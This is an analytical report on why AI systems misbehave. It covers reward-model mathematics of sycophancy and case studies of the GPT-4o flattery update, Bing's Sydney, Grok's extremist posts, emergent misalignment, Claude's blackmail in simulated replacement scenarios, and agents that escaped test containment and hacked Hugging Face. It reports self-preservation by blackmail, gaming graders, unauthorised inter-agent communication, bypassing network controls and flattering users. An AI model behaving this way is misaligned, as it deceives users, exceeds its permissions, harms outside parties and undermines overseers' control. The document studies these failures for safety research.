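Even when an investigator knows which ratings produced a behaviour, two diagnoses may be right at once. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, such as when a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan or drops a correct answer because the user objected. If the people who rate answers tend to like agreement, an accurate reward model passes that preference on to the assistant, although the developers wanted good advice. As with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, the reward model has copied human judgments accurately, and the system trained on it has a specification failure.

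### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

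The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The goal is to maximise

(average of r under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and τ sets the price of that difference. The ideal solution is

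π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The smaller τ is, the more the reward matters.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the assistant can either agree or correct it. Raters like agreement, so the agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than the correction. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, raters prefer the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and τ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the assistant now agrees about 99% of the time.

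With τ = 1, it would agree 62% of the time, exactly as often as the raters prefer agreement. The identity from the first section can therefore divide up the fault. If the intended rate of agreement with false claims is zero, then in percentage points

99 − 0 = (99 − 99) + (99 − 62) + (62 − 0)

The model hits its target, so the first bracket is zero. Maximising the reward contributes 37 points, and the raters' own preference contributes 62. (H is here the rate at which people choose the agreeing answer, which may differ from the rate at which they would give it themselves.)

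The arithmetic is the same as for sampling at a low temperature, but training has put the exaggeration into the model's learned probabilities, so rerunning the model at temperature 1 won't remove it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias of this kind to the KL penalty, calls the extreme case "preference collapse", and proposes a different penalty that aims to match raters' preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above.) Even if the match were perfect, the assistant in the example would still agree with false claims 62% of the time.

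### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. For a given prompt, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) among those answers and m₀ the average among the corrections. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

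Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, p(1 − p) is tiny. Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but that is true only if the reward gap is modest relative to τ. In the example above, a starting model that agreed 1% of the time would still end up agreeing 60% of the time.

Under weak optimisation (a large τ), the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome, so more optimisation doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, the unusually tactful ones, score 2. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. Starting from even odds, training with τ = 1 raises agreement to 62%.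 But with τ = 0.1 the assistant almost never agrees, because the tactful corrections outscore everything else.

Shapira and colleagues also relate the reward to raters' preferences between pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. If the Bradley–Terry formula can fit these preferences exactly, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers when the average log-odds of raters preferring them are positive. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds are still slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so the average reward is higher for correcting answers.

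The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a user's objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

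These results support the mechanism, but the second test is less demanding than it looks because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, so an encouraging style may explain some of the reward gap. For most prompts, corrective answers got the higher reward. However, the researchers found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from, and this comparison is closer to what happens in a real product.

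Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, τ × ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the first example this is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which cancels the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least, but they haven't tested it in training. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also only returns the model to its original rate of agreement, which in the example is half the time.

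### How much raters like agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave what is now the usual explanation of sycophancy. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

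Newer evidence suggests that the preference is weak and often reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much the answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The last column below is calculated from their results and leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, excluding ties |
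|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crdowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In many cases the user was right, so raters should have preferred agreement. The datasets differed most where agreement was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. A diagnosis that refers to "human preference" therefore has to specify which raters it means and what instructions they were given.

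Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter. But the formula for π shows that a weak preference can still matter. Starting from even odds with τ = 0.1, a 59% preference becomes 97%, and even a 52.5% preference becomes 73%. This is only an illustration, because a good reward model would learn to favour agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. The researchers warn that a model may instead learn a general link between agreement and reward. In that case, the raters' choices were sound and the reward model misgeneralised from them. The researchers didn't train any models on these comparisons, so they couldn't test which happens.

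### Agreement from other sources

Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on any reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, each question followed a sentence endorsing a wrong option. Every base model moved towards that option, and moved further when the sentence cited a professor than when it cited an unreliable stranger. That looks like a habit learned from human text, although the researchers had no human participants for comparison. Merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement, so much of the shift wasn't deference.

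In another test, the user replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned them more often than its base model did. The rate had already risen after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on ratings. Later preference training lowered the rate in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage. So a reward that favours agreement can't be the whole explanation for these models, which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

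Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to a suggested option only if the suggestion's effect is larger than the original answer's lead over that option. Post-training made that lead about two to twenty times larger, so a model could change its answer less often even if the user's claim influenced it just as much.

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and a badly written marking guide for these judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write guides for values such as empathy and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They trained a small Llama model with guides that emphasised 20 such values, and with guides that emphasised their opposites. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the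 two conditions grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy; randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that the training target can cause sycophancy without biased human raters, but not how often this happens.

The largest effect in their study came from putting a short profile of the user before the question, which required no training. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An investigator who tests a chatbot without the user's stored profile could therefore miss much of the behaviour.

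### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

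OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

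Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the sycophancy because they measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward also came from whether users liked an answer. Testing the hospital algorithm trained on costs posed a similar difficulty.

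This was a specification failure by OpenAI's own standard, because its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. It was probably also imitation, in the sense that the ratings recorded real approval. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI called its conclusions an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the reward based on that data. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it didn't isolate the effect of any one change.

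Sycophancy was still measurable a year later. In a 2026 post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures have no human baseline, so they don't show whether a friend would agree just as readily. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, on which models protected a user's self-image far more than people did. This suggests that models amplify the human tendency, though it doesn't identify the cause. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy doesn't test how people perceive the answers, and that sycophancy is hard to separate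 from related behaviour.

Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model without ratings or correct answers. The model answered each question several times and predicted what its other answers would be. Training rewarded accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted. Under pressure from a user, the model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%. This shows that a different reward can reduce sycophancy, but not that the old reward caused it, since a fix can work without reversing the original cause.

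### What people value and where they err

Calling the raters biased assumes that they value truth more than their choices suggest. In the example, the agreeing answer scored 0.5 higher. Perhaps the raters value comfort that much and made no mistake. Perhaps they value the two answers equally, and a pleasant tone misled them by 0.5. Or they may prefer the correction by 0.5, but the pleasant tone misled them by 1. Under all three explanations, 62% would choose the agreeing answer. More ratings would measure the 0.5 more precisely, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from preference and how much from error.

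*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and any R is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore R and always produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

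Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this approach doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has an about equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones.

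People still judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI system or an investigator also needs such assumptions, and can't get them from observation alone.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Knowing whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner would distinguish them, provided the observer has correctly understood her reasoning.

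A useful assumption would be that raters' choices reflect their values better when they know the facts. Researchers could then show raters the same two answers with and without a reliable statement of the truth. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they share the user's misconception or because they find the agreeing answer more supportive. Raters who shared the misconception should change their choice once they know the truth, while those who found the agreeing answer more supportive might not. Under the assumption, the part of the preference that disappears counts as error, and the rest may reflect a real value.

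When OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, it similarly assumed that people judge an answer more accurately after living with it. This is reasonable for advice whose results become clear, such as whether to quit a job, but less so if the chatbot has changed the user's judgment in the meantime. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Months of agreement from a chatbot could affect a user's ratings in the same way.

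## Disputed causes in chatbot and agent incidents

People have blamed several faults, including flattery, on a particular kind of training. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed as a general rule that each training signal produces its own kind of misbehaviour. If this is right, an investigator without access to the training records could still infer from a chatbot's behaviour which signal caused it.

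| Training signal | Misbehaviour Byrnes expects | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, mostly by people | Human vices such as pride, jealousy and spite | Bing's chatbot in 2023 |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests | Satisfying the literal rule by any means | OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Approval from an AI judge | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models that present poor work on hard tasks as a success |

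In this report's terms, the first row is imitation and the other three are specification failures. Byrnes expects more training on a signal to produce more of the matching misbehaviour. A model trained on several signals may also behave differently depending on which kind of grader it seems to be facing.

Readers of the proposal objected that the last three rows are one problem, since in each case the model learns to satisfy whatever grades it. Byrnes replied that the tricks that get approval from a person only partly overlap with those that get approval from a language model. But the rows can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The disclaimers alone don't show whether the model was tricking a judge or following a rule literally.

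Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, creates a more serious difficulty. Byrnes accepts that a model trained to predict the outputs of a ruthless rule-follower can become one too, even though it was trained only to predict text. So an investigator also has to ask whose behaviour the training text records. Flattery isn't reliable evidence that training on human approval caused the behaviour, since some models become more likely to give in to users before any training on ratings.

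### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it started arguments with users and sent them defensive, jealous and spiteful messages. It tried to persuade one user, the journalist Kevin Roose, to leave his wife. Microsoft's explanation at the time was that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it sometimes took on the tone of the questions.

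Byrnes attributes the behaviour to text prediction. By his account, Sydney was trained on web text and example answers, without reinforcement learning. A model trained on many dialogues in which a distraught lover begs someone to leave a spouse can generate a similar dialogue.

One reader objected that copying human vices may explain the type of misbehaviour, but not why Sydney was so much worse than other chatbots of its time. This is a strong objection, because those chatbots had also learned from human writing, and a shared cause can't explain why they behaved differently. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no earlier assistant to learn from. That might explain why an early chatbot would imitate fiction or quarrels on the web, but it applies to Sydney's contemporaries too.

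Byrnes's proposal suggests that all the chatbots may have learned the vices from web text, and that training on human approval then suppressed them in the others. If so, the lack of that training was as much a cause of Sydney's behaviour as the web text was. But Sydney may also have differed in its instructions, its example answers or the length of its conversations.

Sydney's behaviour also fits the definition of faithful imitation poorly. People helping a stranger search the web rarely declare love for them and attack their marriage. The behaviour seems human only when compared with how people act in emotional dialogues, and nobody has measured how often people in those dialogues behave this way.

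Microsoft could test these explanations by training one copy of the original base model on example answers alone and another on the same answers followed by ratings, then holding the same conversations with both. If only the first copy became hostile, the lack of training on ratings would explain much of the difference between Sydney and its rivals. If both became hostile, but only after many exchanges, that would support Microsoft's explanation. If neither did, the original examples or instructions would be the next things to check.

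### Grok's extremist posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks there and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed its own instructions to the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, the company adds that the update was "independent of the underlying language model" and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. One of the instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes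 "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company said that an outdated instruction had led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

If xAI is right, Grok copied what people had written in the posts it was reading, and the cause was its instructions rather than a training signal. Byrnes's table has no row for this, but the instructions would count as a contextual factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework for investigating agents.

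In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact points to a change xAI made before the faulty update. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI revised Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed too. The article discusses four incidents, which fits poorly with xAI's description of the July posts as isolated.

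The diagnosis depends on which instructions caused the posts. If the outdated ones did, Grok departed from what xAI wanted because of an accident, whereas if the published one did, Grok gave an extreme version of what xAI had deliberately asked for. On 9 July, Musk offered a third explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This suggests a fault in training, since a model can learn to comply too readily.

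xAI's claim that the update was independent of the language model may be true, but it doesn't clear the model. Neither of the instructions quoted above mentions Hitler. A person told to speak bluntly and risk causing offence might criticise a popular charity. Something in Grok's training, or in the posts it was answering, must have connected that instruction with praise for Hitler.

xAI could separate these causes by giving the same version of Grok the same posts with neither instruction, with each one alone and with both. Repeating the test on another company's model would show how much Grok's own training mattered. xAI has removed the old code and now publishes the system prompt, but outsiders would need the July version of the model to reproduce the incident.

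### Malice learned from insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, reports a series of laboratory experiments. The researchers trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws, without any warning to the user. When the models were then asked about other things, their answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice and deception. Some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. This is the same emergent misalignment that bad career advice produced in OLMo 3.

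No incident prompted the research, so there is no company explanation to assess. The researchers' leading explanation depends on the idea of a *persona*, a character that a language model plays.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model that learns to predict text must learn to write in the voices of many different characters. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot's user is therefore talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. This would explain some otherwise odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

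Owain Evans, who led the research on insecure code, applied this idea to that research in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character that hardly ever appears in human writing. A generally malicious character is much more common. Training on insecure code therefore shifts the Assistant towards general malice, because a character who writes such code is more likely to be generally malicious than otherwise kind and honest.

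Some invented numbers show how this could work. Before the extra training, suppose the model gives the Assistant a 99.899% chance of being helpful, a 0.1% chance of being malicious in general and a 0.001% chance of being malicious only in code. A helpful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and the other two write it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of either malicious character against the helpful one by 0.9/0.05 = 18. After five examples the factor is 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, and the probabilities are

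- malicious in general: about 99%
- malicious only in code: about 1%
- helpful: about 0.05%

The general villain and the specialist predict the code equally well, so the general villain remains 100 times as likely however many examples follow. The difference comes only from the odds the model learned earlier from text. Neural networks don't literally perform this calculation, and Evans says there is no full explanation yet, since the networks can also learn narrow habits.

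Several experiments support the persona explanation. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The code was the same, but a helpful character could now have written it. In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as favourite composers and soups, which together matched Hitler. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views, which the training data did not mention.

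*Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film, which is set in that year. The training examples contained only good goals, so the bad ones must have come from what the model had already learned about the character.

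Researchers at OpenAI found a similar pattern inside a model. Training it on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a feature of its internal activity that they called a "toxic persona", and the feature later became active on requests unrelated to code.

Byrnes counts emergent misalignment as copied human vice, while one reader of the proposal counts it as misgeneralisation. The Nature paper takes the internal evidence as a sign that emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralisation. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Under the definition used here, emergent misalignment is misgeneralisation if the trainers wanted insecure code and no other change. As in the coin game, the training examples fit two rules, here "write insecure code" and "be malicious".

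Imitation helps explain the form the misconduct takes. A model trained on bad code wouldn't praise Nazis unless it had learned from text which opinions a villain holds. But the model is probably copying villains as writers portray them, not programmers who plant security flaws, many of whom may be pleasant about everything else. Under the persona explanation, emergent misalignment is therefore both imitation and misgeneralisation, though the imitation doesn't match any group of people whose behaviour has been measured.

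A more direct test would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text in which people who do wrong in one part of life usually behave decently in others. If training on the same insecure code then produced narrower misconduct in the second model, the stereotype of the all-round villain would be a cause. If both models became equally malicious, that would be evidence against the persona explanation.

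The experiments already rule out the rival explanation that post-training for safety creates the problem. A base model trained on insecure code also became misaligned, and at a higher rate than the assistant version in the same test. The rates are uncertain because the base model answered every question with code, which made it hard to distinguish broad misalignment from the insecure code it had learned to write.

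### Blackmail in simulated workplaces

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its AI model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. According to the system card, quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic tested 16 models in all and found that other companies' models had the problem too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. The engineer was fictional, so these figures measure behaviour in a staged scene, not harm to anyone.

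Anthropic investigated the cause and published its answer a year later. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as the training that improves its abilities.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

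They mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had no examples of Claude using tools to act by itself. They suggest that in the test Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably learned this expectation from science fiction.

In one of their experiments, which used a related scene where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI another name. This is good evidence for the persona account, since only the character changed. But the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so safety training had not made even that character behave reliably in such scenes.

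In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AI before teaching it to chat. The stories didn't involve blackmail, but the model misbehaved less in the tests. A larger set of documents, which also described the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that expectations about AI affect the behaviour, but not that science fiction created it, because good examples could outweigh a bad habit from any source. Removing text about AI from pretraining is a more direct test, and it reduced misaligned choices in the much smaller models that Tice and colleagues trained.

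The case against the second explanation is weaker than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning and concluded that rewards were not the source. But according to Anthropic's public account, those runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness. They provide little evidence on whether training on coding or other demanding tasks encourages a model to pursue its goals at any cost.

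Anthropic has also stated this conclusion more strongly in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the "original source" of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The technical post supports a weaker claim, that such text contributed and that safety training failed to correct it.

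*Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* diagnoses the blackmail differently, listing it under specification gaming and describing the model as pursuing an internal objective of self-preservation. The blackmail would be a specification failure as defined here only if some training target had rewarded self-preservation or something close to it, and the blackmail test alone can't show that.

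Some critics blame the prompt. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi quotes a test suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on one line about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, the researchers had come close to telling the model what to do. Zvi adds that the result is still worrying, because real users will also write careless prompts.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute more broadly criticize research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, which relied on impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee named Nim, whose longest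 "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and words that assume a human-like mind. They accept that a badly specified reward could lead a model to deceive, and that models could copy the many human schemes described in their training text. But they argue that researchers often haven't ruled out more mundane explanations.

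A more mundane explanation for the result of the blackmail test is that the emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the model continues the obvious plot. Anthropic later gave a similar diagnosis. The two sides still differ in emphasis, because a model that treats real work as a story could do real damage if that work resembled a thriller.

As a control, researchers could give the model the same emails but tell it that it is playing a human employee who is about to lose a job. If it blackmailed the engineer just as often, human schemes would be the likelier source of the behavior. If it did so only when playing an AI, stories about AI would be the likelier source. Asking people to play the same part would supply the missing human baseline, although they might also choose blackmail more readily in a game than real employees would.

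No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog still found other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code. Those failures may have different causes, so a diagnosis of the blackmail doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI models working as agents when the models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack.

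OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident: the agents cheated to score well, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI also says it had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. In later tests, restoring the usual ChatGPT setup and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

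The figures for persistence cover the 898 tasks in the main test, 198 of which (22%) no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task: (93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks played a large part, although agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to discuss them.

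Byrnes presents the incident as the standard example of how training with automatic checks teaches models to satisfy a rule by any means. OpenAI's records partly support this. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and the training reinforced it. This is a specification failure because the reward favoured conduct that OpenAI didn't want.

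But many of the agents had nothing to gain from continuing. They already had the correct answer, obtained by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They carried on for days without improving their scores. An agent optimising for the actual check would have stopped. It seems more likely that training had taught the agents to guess what a grader would reward and pursue it persistently, and that they did the same in a test where the guess was wrong. If so, the agents misgeneralised a habit that came from an earlier specification failure.

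OpenAI also suspects that the unauthorised communication was misgeneralisation. It trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the habit spread to agents that were meant to work alone. The adoption of goals looks more like copying, but the agents copied each other instead of people. The agent that followed an expert bot through coloured spheres made a similar mistake. A reader of Byrnes's proposal also said that some of what went wrong had spread among the agents through their messages, which no list of training signals would reveal. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

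Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests came from an outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

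Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its later assessment of four such incidents. It now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

Anthropic tested whether a sincere mistake about the setting could explain the most serious incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual pieces of evidence without the preceding history. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but generally continued until the evidence was unmistakable. A sincere mistake therefore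 can't be the whole explanation.

The origin of the biased reasoning is unknown. Anthropic found examples of it during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the rewards didn't directly encourage it. People also explain away inconvenient evidence, so the model may have learned the habit from human text. No one has yet tested this. One way would be to give human security testers the same misleading instructions and gradual signs that their target was real. The study would need a convincing imitation of the internet so that the testers didn't attack a real company.

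There is better evidence about recklessness. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the model it started from did not misbehave to the same degree. Rewarded cheating can therefore produce this behavior, at least in simulations. But Anthropic doesn't consider it the only cause of its own or other companies' incidents, and tasks that allowed cheating made up far more of the experiment's training than of an ordinary model's.

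Outside investigators have had limited opportunities to check these diagnoses. OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The training in which cheating increased had begun in May and June, so the reviewers could more easily establish what the agents did than why they had become inclined to do it. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' verbatim reasoning and for treating the problem as more ordinary than it is.

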